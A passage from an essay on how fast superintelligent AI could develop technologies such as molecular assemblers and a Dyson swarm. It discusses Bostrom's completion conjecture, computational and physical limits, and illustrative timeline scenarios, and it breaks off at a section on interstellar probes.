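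He also doubts that AI workers would spread as slowly as cars or trains did, since they would fit into the economy much as newly arrived skilled workers do. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says that AI has so far spread extraordinarily fast, without the roadblocks people expected. But most of what has spread is software, which a company can install in an afternoon and remove the next day if it doesn't work.

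A few tasks might also remain hard to automate for a long time. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links because the slowest ones limit total output however fast the others improve. Binder answers that workers who leave automated jobs can do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before labour ran short. Moving workers this way suits a task like sorting parcels better than one that takes years to learn, such as polishing the mirrors for a chipmaking machine.

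His main reply to the prospect of regulation is competition. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state could welcome them and take the profits. If the United States held back and China did not, China's output, doubling every year, would quadruple in two years. That advantage would extend to weapons, so even a country that disliked the technology might feel forced to adopt it. An agreement between the two would not be enough, because every other country would face the same temptation.

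Competition between countries makes a permanent worldwide ban hard to imagine, but it may not remove ordinary delays. Countries have given up useful technologies that their rivals kept when the disadvantage seemed bearable, as Germany did with nuclear power. The pressure to keep up would be far stronger once some country was visibly doubling its industry every year. In the first few years, while today's factories were still building the first generation of robots, growth would be much less visible, and permits and public resistance could cause the longest delays.

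A reader who reposted the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), in which Binder discusses his series, objected that his analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the calculations, which give the fastest growth that certain machines would allow. How close an economy would come to that limit depends on how people choose to use the machines, which input-output tables don't measure.

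### When the laboratory has to be built first

The formula for the wait puts construction after the experiments, but many experiments need equipment that nobody has built yet, so slow construction slows research too. If five of the 20 six-month rounds in the earlier example each needed a new instrument that took a year to build, the experiments would take 15 years instead of ten. If an automated industry could deliver each instrument in a month, the experiments would take less than ten and a half years.

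Chips are the clearest case, because AI runs on them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which AI designs better robots, the robots build more chip factories, and the chips train and run better AI. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while chip production probably has the longest delay in the loop. Slow chip production therefore limits how many fast AIs can run and delays the faster hardware that would raise s.

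The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not be enough to cause it on its own. If they are right, a superhuman AI that could only think would change the economy much less than one with access to robots.

Forethought expects the robots to come later. Physical work is harder to automate than thinking, and millions of robots would take years to make, whereas the owner of a good AI model can run millions of copies almost at once. Some kinds of technological progress, probably including particle physics, might not accelerate until the industrial explosion has begun, because they need physical infrastructure for experiments. The Large Hadron Collider took about ten years to build. If a larger collider took as long, a mind at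 s = 1,000,000 would have ten million subjective years to plan its first experiment there.

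## Whether every physically possible technology can be reached

Factories that double every 16 days still need a first factory. For some technologies there may never be one, because nothing people can build with present tools leads to it. No one could then reach those technologies, however fast they thought or built.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if research and development do not effectively cease (*The Future of Humanity*, 2009).

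Bostrom uses "possible" to mean consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture concerns capabilities, so it doesn't require anyone to build a particular device, or to use a capability once it exists. If a drug does the same job as a medical nanobot, the capability exists even if nobody ever builds the nanobot. A civilisation that collapses or permanently bans research is not a counterexample, because the conjecture applies only if research and development continue. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a shorter version that drops the words "important" and "basic" and covers every capability physics allows. This version is stronger, since one unobtainable capability would refute it, even a useless one.

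Bostrom expects completion because he thinks a neglected technology gets easier to develop as other technology and science advance. Either people find an indirect route to the same capability, or better instruments and theories make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never managed to build it. A century later, engineers reached the same capability through electronics.

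He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even as other research continues. He adds that someone can find the general idea plausible without believing it is strictly true.

In later work, Bostrom calls the end point of technological development "technological maturity", which a civilisation reaches when its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. Maturity is a weaker condition than completion, because a mature civilisation could still lack a few things that physics permits.

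### Deutsch's dichotomy

The physicist David Deutsch (2011) makes a claim that sounds similar in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He says that any physical transformation, "to be performed in a given time with given resources", is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". One of his examples is a simple fusion reactor, which is beyond present technology although physicists are confident that no law rules it out. In discussing optimism, he applies the same reasoning to disease. A sick person is a physical object, and no law forbids turning that object into the same person in good health, except after some kinds of brain damage.

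The claim has content because it denies that there are transformations that the laws of physics permit but no knowledge could bring about. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the objection that the claim is a tautology, since people who know how to solve a problem obviously know how to solve it.

Deutsch and others have tried to make this precise in constructor theory, which aims to restate physics in terms of which transformations are possible. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), a constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a catalyst or a factory robot can. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) counts a task as possible if there is no finite limit on how accurately and reliably constructors could perform it, and impossible otherwise. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) adds that a possible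 task is not guaranteed to occur.

Bostrom predicts what continued research will achieve, while Deutsch describes what the right knowledge would make possible, without promising that anyone will ever have it. If humanity researched for a billion years and never found the knowledge needed for some important machine, Deutsch could still be right, but Bostrom's conjecture would look very doubtful. Deutsch holds that the future of civilisation is unknowable because it depends on knowledge nobody has created yet.

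Deutsch's phrase about time and resources matters for fast timelines. Building a Dyson swarm is a different transformation from building one within 20 years starting from present industry, and the laws of nature may permit the first but forbid the second. Anyone who cites Deutsch to argue for a quick result has to show that physics permits the quick version.

### The missing steps

The argument that a superintelligence will soon have whatever physics allows needs five claims:

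1. Known physics does not forbid the technology.
2. The true laws of physics do not forbid it either, and enough energy and matter are within reach.
3. Some sequence of tools leads to it from the tools people have now.
4. A superintelligence can find that sequence, and a working design, with the computing power it can get.
5. It can then finish the thinking, the experiments and the construction quickly.

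Writers often go from the first claim straight to the last. If Bostrom's conjecture is true, a route exists and can be found, though only in the long run. Deutsch's dichotomy doesn't establish either point, because it assumes that someone already has the knowledge.

### A route from present tools

Let S₀ be the set of things people can make today, S₁ the set of things they could make using S₀, and so on. A technology is reachable if it appears somewhere in this sequence. Under constructor theory's composition principle, a chain of possible tasks is itself a possible task, so everything at the end of a workable chain is possible. The argument for fast AI depends on the converse, that everything possible lies at the end of some chain that starts from present tools, and the principle doesn't imply that.

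A technology might be unreachable if it is a machine that only another machine of the same kind could build. Molecular manufacturing can look like an example, because the obvious tool for building a device that places atoms precisely is another such device.

Engineers have solved such circular problems before. In the nineteenth century, machinists made flat metal plates without already having a flat one to compare them with. They rubbed three rough plates together in pairs and scraped off the high spots. Two plates can fit each other if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all fit one another only if they are all flat. The method produces a precise tool from imprecise ones, the kind of indirect route Bostrom expects people to find.

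Living cells are the best evidence that defenders of molecular machinery have. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules in an order that a gene specifies. Its existence proves that some molecular machines are possible and that at least one route led to them from simple chemicals. Cells use ribosomes to make the proteins that ribosomes contain, which seems circular, but biologists think early ribosomes consisted of RNA alone, because RNA still does the joining.

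Cells are weaker evidence that other kinds of machine can be reached. Their parts are soft, work in water and move largely by random jostling, so they do not show that there is a route to stiff machinery that builds in a vacuum. Evolution also had billions of years to produce them. But it could keep only changes that worked, or at least did little harm, at every step, whereas an engineer can spend ten years on parts that are useless until the last one is ready. An engineer can therefore follow routes that were closed to evolution, provided that somebody can physically build each stage.

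### Searching for the design

Even if a design exists, finding it may take more computation than any computer can perform. Suppose designing a machine involves n yes-or-no choices, and each rule the design must satisfy concerns at most three of them. One rule might be "use a steel shaft, a slower motor, or a larger bearing". Deciding whether some set of choices satisfies all the rules is called 3-SAT. The obvious method is to try all 2^n combinations.

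*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an improved method from 1985 that needs roughly φ^n steps for n choices, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Lloyd's one-kilogram ultimate laptop could perform about 2 × 10^68 operations in the present age of the universe. At one operation per step, it could handle at most 227 choices by trying every combination, or about 327 with the 1985 method. A computer a million times faster could handle 20 more choices by trying every combination and 29 more with the 1985 method.

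These figures are for the worst case, the most difficult problem of each size. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. ETH, which computer scientists had long suspected was true, says that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Under ETH, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest problems, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The proofs show that for any ε above zero, however small, there is a method that takes about 2^(εn) steps, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a simpler, 18-page proof a month later.

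The discovery doesn't help anyone design a machine. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

Nobody knows whether 3-SAT has a method that is fast in the stricter sense, taking a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If it does, then P = NP, which means roughly that whenever a computer can check an answer quickly, it can also find one quickly. For a designer with a good simulator, finding a machine that works would then be not much harder than testing one. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the chance that P ≠ NP at 96%. He lowered it from 97% to 95% when ETH was disproved, then raised it to 96% after AI systems proved VP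 ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

Even if P and NP differ, a particular machine could be easy to design. Gwern's point about worst cases applies here too, since an engineer needs to solve only one problem. Programs routinely solve practical problems of the 3-SAT type with millions of variables, far more than the few hundred the worst case would suggest, because such problems usually have structure that a program can exploit.

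An engineer can also change the problem. In Gwern's example, a warehouse robot sees poorly, and painting lines on the floor is easier than solving computer vision. In cryptography, where people make problems hard on purpose, spies often steal the key or tamper with the computer instead of solving the mathematical problem.

Settling for a nearly perfect answer also helps, but not always. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in 2026, implies that for some problems a good approximation is as hard to guarantee as an exact answer. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method can always get at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, but guaranteeing noticeably more is as hard as solving 3-SAT. This limit also applies only to guarantees, and ordinary networks are often much easier.

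None of this proves that designing a nanofactory is an easy search problem. A search is hardest when near misses look no better than complete failures, because the searcher then can't tell which direction to try next. The search for working proteins is not always like that, since evolution improved many of them in small steps from versions that worked badly.

### Questions that no computer can answer

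Some problems, called undecidable, have no general method of solution, however much time is available. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

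Undecidable questions also arise about matter. The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its two lowest energy levels, as *Comment on "On the uncomputability of the spectral gap"* (2016) explains. Whether a gap remains as the number of particles grows without limit strongly affects how a material behaves at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a gap remains, even from a complete description of the forces between neighbouring particles. The proof encodes a computer program in those forces so that whether the gap remains depends on whether the program ever stops, which means that an algorithm that could always determine the first could also solve Turing's problem.

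*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Cubitt, Lucia and colleagues, 2018) extended the result from flat sheets of particles to chains. Some of the chains in the paper have a steady gap until they reach an enormous length, and then lose it. No algorithm can calculate that length for every chain of this kind, so tests on short chains may give no information about long ones.

This has limited relevance to engineering, because the undecidable question concerns infinitely large systems and every machine is finite. For n particles with two states each, the energies come from a table with 2^n rows and columns, so a large enough computer could calculate the gap, though doing so may be impractical. The particles in these proofs are also highly artificial, and the 2015 paper leaves open whether more natural materials behave the same way.

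Two papers narrow the result further. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) finds that in one dimension, slight changes to the forces remove the undecidability, so a finite computation can settle whether there is a gap. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) studies a version of the gap that ignores effects at a material's edges. An algorithm can produce upper limits that close in on the true value, but no algorithm can produce lower limits that do so.

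An engineer needs only one material that demonstrably works, not a procedure that classifies every conceivable material. The engineer can measure a sample of the right size even if nobody could have calculated the result.

### Energy, matter and unknown laws

Some projects break no law of physics but need more resources than anyone could gather. The Large Hadron Collider gives each proton about seven trillion electronvolts in a ring 27 kilometres around. To study the energies at which quantum effects are thought to become important for gravity, physicists would need to give each proton more than 10^15 times as much energy. Even ignoring the energy that protons lose as they turn, a ring with the same magnets would be about 5,000 light years around, and a proton would take about 5,000 years to complete one lap.

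A defender of Bostrom's conjecture can answer that someone may invent a much smaller accelerator. Even if nobody can, the conjecture isn't refuted, because Bostrom counts a technology as possible only if it respects material constraints. But then we can't tell which capabilities the conjecture covers until we know how much energy and matter a civilisation can collect.

People can also be wrong about what physics allows. Newton's laws set no limit on speed, so in 1850 a physicist could have said that they permitted a ship faster than light. Relativity ruled this out in 1905. New physics can also show that more is possible than people thought. In the twentieth century, nuclear physicists turned one element into another, which nineteenth-century chemists had good reason to think nobody could do.

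Unknown physical laws seem unlikely to rule out molecular machines or solar collectors, because these would operate at ordinary energies, where experiments have tested quantum mechanics and gravity very thoroughly. The risk is greater for proposals that depend on untested physics, such as computers on the verge of becoming black holes.

### Neither omniscient nor omnipotent

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude in their 2026 report that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They expect AI to go well beyond human intelligence but list six kinds of limits it would still face.

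| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast signals travel, how fast matter can compute, how much information fits in a space |
| Real time | Experiments on things nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as organisms and economies |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are achievable with finite space and energy, and how fast anyone can build them |
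| Ignorance | Prediction and control, because knowledge is incomplete and measurements are imprecise |
| Complexity theory | Problems whose solution takes too much computation, although approximations often work well |
| Logic | Questions that no proof or program can settle |

They warn that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. They think even AI far above the human level would not necessarily be able to cure ageing, build Dyson spheres or rearrange matter at will with nanobots.

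That modest conclusion counts against confidence on both sides. The six limits are real, but nobody has shown that any of them forbids a Dyson swarm. Most entries in the table bear more directly on how long things take, or how well anyone can predict them, than on whether they can exist.

### "Eventually" sets no date

The truth of Bostrom's conjecture does not depend on whether a technology takes ten years or a million. In a shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asks people who doubt radical technologies whether they doubt "ultimate feasibility" or only the timescale, much as Yudkowsky asked sceptics in 1998. The question does not support the claim that such technologies will arrive soon, because a sceptic can agree that they will arrive within 10,000 years and still expect none this century.

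A fast mind shortens the years needed to reach a technology only if those years would be spent thinking. The table shows how long different amounts of serial work, W, would take at the speedup estimated for OpenAI's fast service and at a speedup of a million.

| Serial work needed | Time at s = 225 | Time at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 44 years | under 4 days |
| 1 billion years | 4.4 million years | 1,000 years |
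| 10^15 years | 4.4 trillion years | 1 billion years |
| No limit | never | never |

A faster AI finishes a finite amount of thinking sooner, but it still can't finish an endless search. Suppose an AI tests every possible design, starting with the smallest. If one of them works, the AI will eventually reach it. If none works, the search never ends, and the failures so far never prove that the next design will fail. Similarly, no wait, however long, could refute the conjecture that every physically possible technology can be reached.

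Even if a search eventually ends, there may be no useful limit on how long it takes. Mathematicians study this with the "busy beaver" problem, which asks how long the simplest kind of computer can run before it stops. With two symbols and five internal states, the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, it is known to exceed a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below. As states are added, the longest run grows faster than any formula a computer can evaluate.

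Forecasts for real problems can be wrong in the other direction. The complexity theorist William Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, which was too optimistic. In January 2026 he expected to wait another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came within about seven months.

### Slowing down near the limits

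Progress may slow as a technology approaches what physics allows. Large electric motors already turn more than 95% of the electricity they use into motion, so no discovery can raise their efficiency by more than 5 percentage points. Spacecraft are much further from their limit, the speed of light. The fastest so far, the Parker Solar Probe, reached about 190 kilometres a second, or roughly 1/1,600 of that limit.

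Suppose each round of research halves the gap between a technology and its limit. After seven rounds the technology is past 99% of its limit, and after 20 it is within a millionth. If each round also takes twice as much work as the one before, the first seven rounds together take 127 times as much work as the first round alone, and all 20 take more than a million times as much. A civilisation could therefore reach technological maturity, which requires only that it come close to the limits, long before it had perfected everything.

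Genewein and colleagues describe the pace of progress as depending on how fast resources grow compared with difficulty. They estimate that the effective computing power available for AI, which counts better software as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a step forward takes one year if each step needs ten times as much computing as the last, and two years if each needs a hundred times as much. They add that self-reinforcing growth usually meets some obstacle well before it becomes infinite, and so follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off.

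This is a good reason to doubt series such as Yudkowsky's ever shorter doublings, but it does not show that the levelling-off is near. Nobody has built a working molecular manufacturing system, so there is no performance record in which to look for one. Even where a record exists, it is hard to see a limit coming from the early part. On the logistic, the standard S-shaped curve, a technology at 1% of its limit still has 99% of its original percentage growth rate.

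## Estimates for three technologies

In a July 2026 essay for Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho complained that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. Their example is Cotra's forecast of near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of superhuman AI. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that, as Cotra argues, AIs would far surpass human experts once they took over AI research. But she also assumes that enough such AIs could then build almost anything within a couple of years, which would be true only if a shortage of excellent workers were the main obstacle to these technologies.

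Forecasts of economic growth don't answer this. Even if AI raised world output a hundredfold, that figure would not tell us whether anybody could upload a brain or travel to another star. Denain and Ho propose a more direct method:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One of their examples is a probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
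2. Make assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies exist, how fast they run and what physical tools they can use.
3. Estimate how long that AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

The only public example they can think of is Binder's work on solar power after the automation of labour.

These estimates also answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. Suppose a billion AIs, each about as good as the best human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years. A billion smarter AIs could surely do it in that time too, so the estimate is an upper limit on how long they would need. If the expert-level AIs could not do it, we learn less, because a smarter AI might find a method they would miss, but we could then debate which extra abilities it would need.

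### The record of exploratory engineering

Working out from known physics whether a future machine could function, before anyone can build it, is called exploratory engineering. Denain and Ho defend it with two successes. In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Gunpowder's exhaust leaves at roughly one kilometre a second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much full as empty. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, at about 4.4 kilometres a second, the ratio is only 13. A rocket first reached outer space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. The other success is the writer Arthur C. Clarke's proposal that three satellites in fixed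 positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere, which was about 19 years ahead of its time.

Denain and Ho admit that they selected these examples, and that the record might look much less favorable if we could see all the failed attempts. Drexler's 1995 forecasts are one example. According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he came last in a review of seven futurists' 30-year forecasts from that year. He had predicted complete molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and revived cryonics patients by 2026. The same commenter credits him with a good forecast in 1986 of a global hypertext system like the web.

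Drexler's failed forecast was about dates, whereas Tsiolkovsky calculated what was feasible without giving a date. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make a similar distinction about their own use of the method. They find it much easier to show that a machine is compatible with known physics than that people could plausibly reach it. For nanotechnology, they call it a "far more subtle task" to estimate when, how and if anyone could build the machines.

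The formula T = W/s + Nτ + B is a way to attempt that harder estimate. The three cases below assume that AIs match the best human experts at all intellectual work, run in as many copies as are useful, and have laboratories and robots, and that nobody bans the project. The values of W, N, τ and B in the scenario tables are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, so the totals show only what would follow if those values were right.

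### Atomically precise manufacturing

*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research* describes the mature technology as nanoscale machinery that can join small molecules into many kinds of excellent products, quickly and at low cost. The first assembler would need only to build complicated parts to an atomic design, including the parts for another assembler.

Drexler set out his proposal for a desktop factory in a 2003 exchange of letters with the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley, presented in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). The factory would contain computers, conveyors and positioning arms of many sizes. The smallest arms would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place and bring them together, a process called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random in a liquid, but here each molecule would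 meet only its intended partner, which should prevent most unwanted reactions. Drexler calculated that parts a million times smaller could repeat their motions a million times as often, and that each arm could carry out perhaps a million reactions a second.

Smalley had earlier raised two objections to building with individual atoms. The "fingers" needed to control all the atoms in a reaction would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his arms neither have nor need such fingers. They would position whole molecules, as an enzyme does, and the atoms in those molecules are already bonded together.

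Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. The known ones work in water, and life's water-based chemistry cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the materials modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes or living cells, because machinery would position the molecules. In his last letter, Smalley accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but he expected the wrong reaction most of the time. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

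The dispute is therefore about the length of that list, which experiments can settle. The US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's analysis in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such a system could use, how often it would make mistakes or how fast it would run, and recommended experiments to find out. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler calls the council's recommendations favourable.

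### What laboratories could build by 2026

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of reaction that Smalley doubted. The team works at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies and includes Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who have worked on Drexler's programme for decades. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a surface. In the team's version, a flat silicon chip moves above a surface dotted with tall molecules. Each molecule stands on three legs and holds up a pair of carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom.

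The experimenters first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site. They then knock the iodine off one of the molecules, line it up with the site and switch off the voltage. They repeatedly bring the chip and the molecule together and pull them apart, taking an image after every attempt. Each attempt goes 50 picometres closer (less than half the length of the carbon pair). When the carbon gets close enough, it bonds to the silicon. As the chip pulls away, the carbon's bond to the molecule breaks, and the pair stays on the chip. The mechanical movement supplies the energy for the reaction.

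It worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs of atoms in an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the chip, which made a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. When they built two such chains side by side, the final step worked 27 times out of 32.

This answers part of Smalley's objection, because the right reaction usually happened without water or enzymes. It does not show that many reactions are reliable, since the experiments used one kind of molecule to build a few small structures at four degrees above absolute zero. Calculations also gave limited help with the details. The calculated strengths of the two bonds that could break were within about 1% of each other. The bond that had to break was slightly stronger, yet it broke almost every time. Another unwanted product has two possible explanations, and Cowie and colleagues say that further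 work is needed to tell which is right. Resolving each surprise of this kind takes more rounds of experiments.

An assembler would also have to be far more reliable. A part with a million carbon atoms would need 500,000 of these placements. For an even chance of making the part without a mistake, the assembler could fail at most about 1.4 times per million placements, nearly 50,000 times less often than placements fail now. A machine that could detect and repair its mistakes could be much less accurate. At Drexler's million reactions a second, the part would take half a second to build, while at one placement an hour (an illustrative rate) it would take 57 years.

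The apparatus also cannot make anything like itself. It is far larger than what it builds, and each placement uses up a molecule that chemists prepared beforehand. In *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, Posch (2026) calls the work another step towards advanced nanotechnology but not yet the leap to molecular assemblers.

In 2003, Drexler recommended starting instead with molecules that assemble themselves into simple machines in liquid. Each generation of machines would then give more control over the next. Self-assembly is also still advancing. *Universal 3D nanoscale assembly with DNA polycubes* (Diep, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small kit of cube-shaped DNA blocks that assemble themselves into whatever three-dimensional shape the designer chooses. But each block contains many atoms, so the method gives much coarser control than placing pairs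 of carbon atoms.

Automation may shorten the rounds. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that finds carbon monoxide molecules on copper, assigns each to a target and moves it there with a microscope tip while correcting for the instrument's drift. People used to do much of this slow work themselves.

### From design to the first assembler

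Drexler writes in another version of his article, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies*, that the "chain of required developments remains long", running from protein engineering through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck at each stage, and AI to determine how quickly the design gets done. That would make W/s the largest term in the formula. Someone who shares Smalley's doubts would expect Nτ, the time spent finding out which reactions work, to be a larger share of the total.

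| Scenario | Serial work (W) | Experiments (Nτ) | Construction (B) | Total at s = 100 | Total at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 500 years | 20 rounds of 2 weeks | 6 months | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Slow | 10,000 years | 100 rounds of 2 months | 3 years | 120 years | 20 years |

In both scenarios, thinking takes most of the time at a speedup of 100, so a faster mind helps a great deal, but experiments take most of the time at a speedup of a million. The slow scenario would still take about 20 years at that speedup, because its 100 rounds of experiments take nearly 17 years.

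Construction matters less because the goal is a single small machine. Construction could take longer if the first assembler needed a long series of special instruments, each required to build the next.

*The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the EA Forum, estimates that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speedup could develop molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes in "five years or so". The author reasons that humans would get at least that far in another 500 years, and divides by 100. The result is close to the fast scenario's 6.3 years because thinking takes up five of those years. At a millionfold speedup, the same division would give less than five hours, while the fast scenario would still take about 15 months.

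The play-money prediction market *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take* covers the delay before the first assembler. Traders put 51% on a delay of six months to a year, 9% on one to two years and 30% on anything longer. Few people seem to have traded on it, and four of the options stand at exactly 1.5%, so the figures show what a handful of enthusiasts think. For the assembler to arrive within a year, experiments and construction together must take less than a year, however fast the AI thinks. Twelve two-week rounds of experiments and six months of building would just fit.

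### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm may need fewer new ideas than an assembler, but it needs vastly more construction. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that humans could one day settle other galaxies, because if we could, older civilisations could have reached us already, which makes it more puzzling that we see none. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task, so they expect self-copying machines and artificial intelligence to become available over the next few millennia. On this estimate, much of the wait comes before construction starts, and a fast mind could shorten that part.

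Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm is built with material from Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to throw rock into space, where factories turn it into more collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaches Mercury as useful power, that a tenth of that power lifts rock, that half of the rock is usable, and that it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector in the right orbit. They calculate that the machines would dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and remove most of it in the last four years.

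We can calculate the swarm's growth rate from their figures. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, of which a collector provides about 300 watts for lifting. Lifting a kilogram takes nine megajoules, so each square metre of collector can lift about 1,050 kilograms a year. Half of that is usable, and a new square metre needs 3.9 kilograms, so each square metre supplies enough material for about 135 more every year. With k = 135 a year and a delay of L = 5 years, the earlier equation for growth with delays, g = k e^(−gL), gives g = 0.98 a year, or a doubling time of eight and a half months.

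Without the five-year delay, the collectors would double in less than two days, so the delay accounts for nearly all of the doubling time. If the factories could place a collector within four months, the swarm would double every month. A superhuman AI would therefore gain far more from faster factories than from more efficient solar cells. The calculation also leaves out most of the machinery. The swarm needs more excavators, launchers, refineries and robots as it grows, and these could take longer to make than reflective sheets.

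Heat could be another problem. The plan allows nine megajoules to launch each kilogram of rock and another 81 for processing and losses, which is several times the energy needed to vaporise the rock. Machines could not survive using most of that energy on the ground. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest processing the rock in orbit, which would avoid much of the problem. If the launchers wasted 5% of their energy as heat, the departing rock could carry that heat away, which would make the rock about 450 degrees hotter.

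The swarm may not need all of Mercury. Half of the planet's mass would cover the whole sphere with iron half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of the surface to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. The film alone would use about a thousandth of the planet. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong calls taking planets apart the conservative assumption, because avoiding this would require much better materials.

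### Forty-four doublings

The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and the sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(3.8 × 10^26 / 1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 44.

| Doubling time | 44 doublings take |
|---|---|
| 16 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 month | 3.7 years |
| 8.5 months | 31 years |
| 5 years | 220 years |

The first row uses Binder's estimate for an automated solar industry on Earth, but it could not complete all 44 doublings there. After about 13 doublings, the industry would need all the sunlight that strikes the planet, and it would run out of land well before that. The other 31 would have to take place in space, where conditions are different.

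Some of the differences help. Collectors near Mercury get more than six times as much sunlight as they would near the Earth, and without night they need few batteries, which make up part of the cost of Binder's system. Other differences slow the work down. A spacecraft on the usual fuel-saving path takes about three and a half months to reach Mercury from the Earth, so an industry that depended on parts from home could not double every 16 days. Iron-air batteries and many industrial processes use air or water, which Mercury almost entirely lacks. Engineers would have to invent a version of each process that works in a vacuum with Mercury's minerals, and test it there. Nobody has calculated whether 16 days is too long or too short for space.

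An AI on Earth would also be slow to supervise a mine on Mercury, because light takes about four to twelve minutes to get there. For a mind at s = 1,000,000, an eight-minute delay is 15 subjective years, so the AI would have to run a copy of itself near the mine.

| Scenario | Serial work (W) | Experiments (Nτ) | Construction (B) | Total at s = 100 | Total at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
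| Fast | 500 years | 10 rounds of 6 months | 3 years, then 44 doublings of 1 month | 17 years | 12 years |
| Slow | 1,000 years | 20 rounds of 1 year | 10 years, then 44 doublings of 5 years | 260 years | 250 years |

Construction takes the most time in both scenarios. In the slow one, thinking 10,000 times faster would save only ten of the 260 years, while cutting the doubling time from five years to four would save 44.

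Few people have published a forecast of the delay between superhuman AI and a complete Dyson swarm. The 31-year estimate in *Eternity in six hours* starts when working machines are already on Mercury, so it leaves out the time needed to design, test and transport them.

### Probes to other stars

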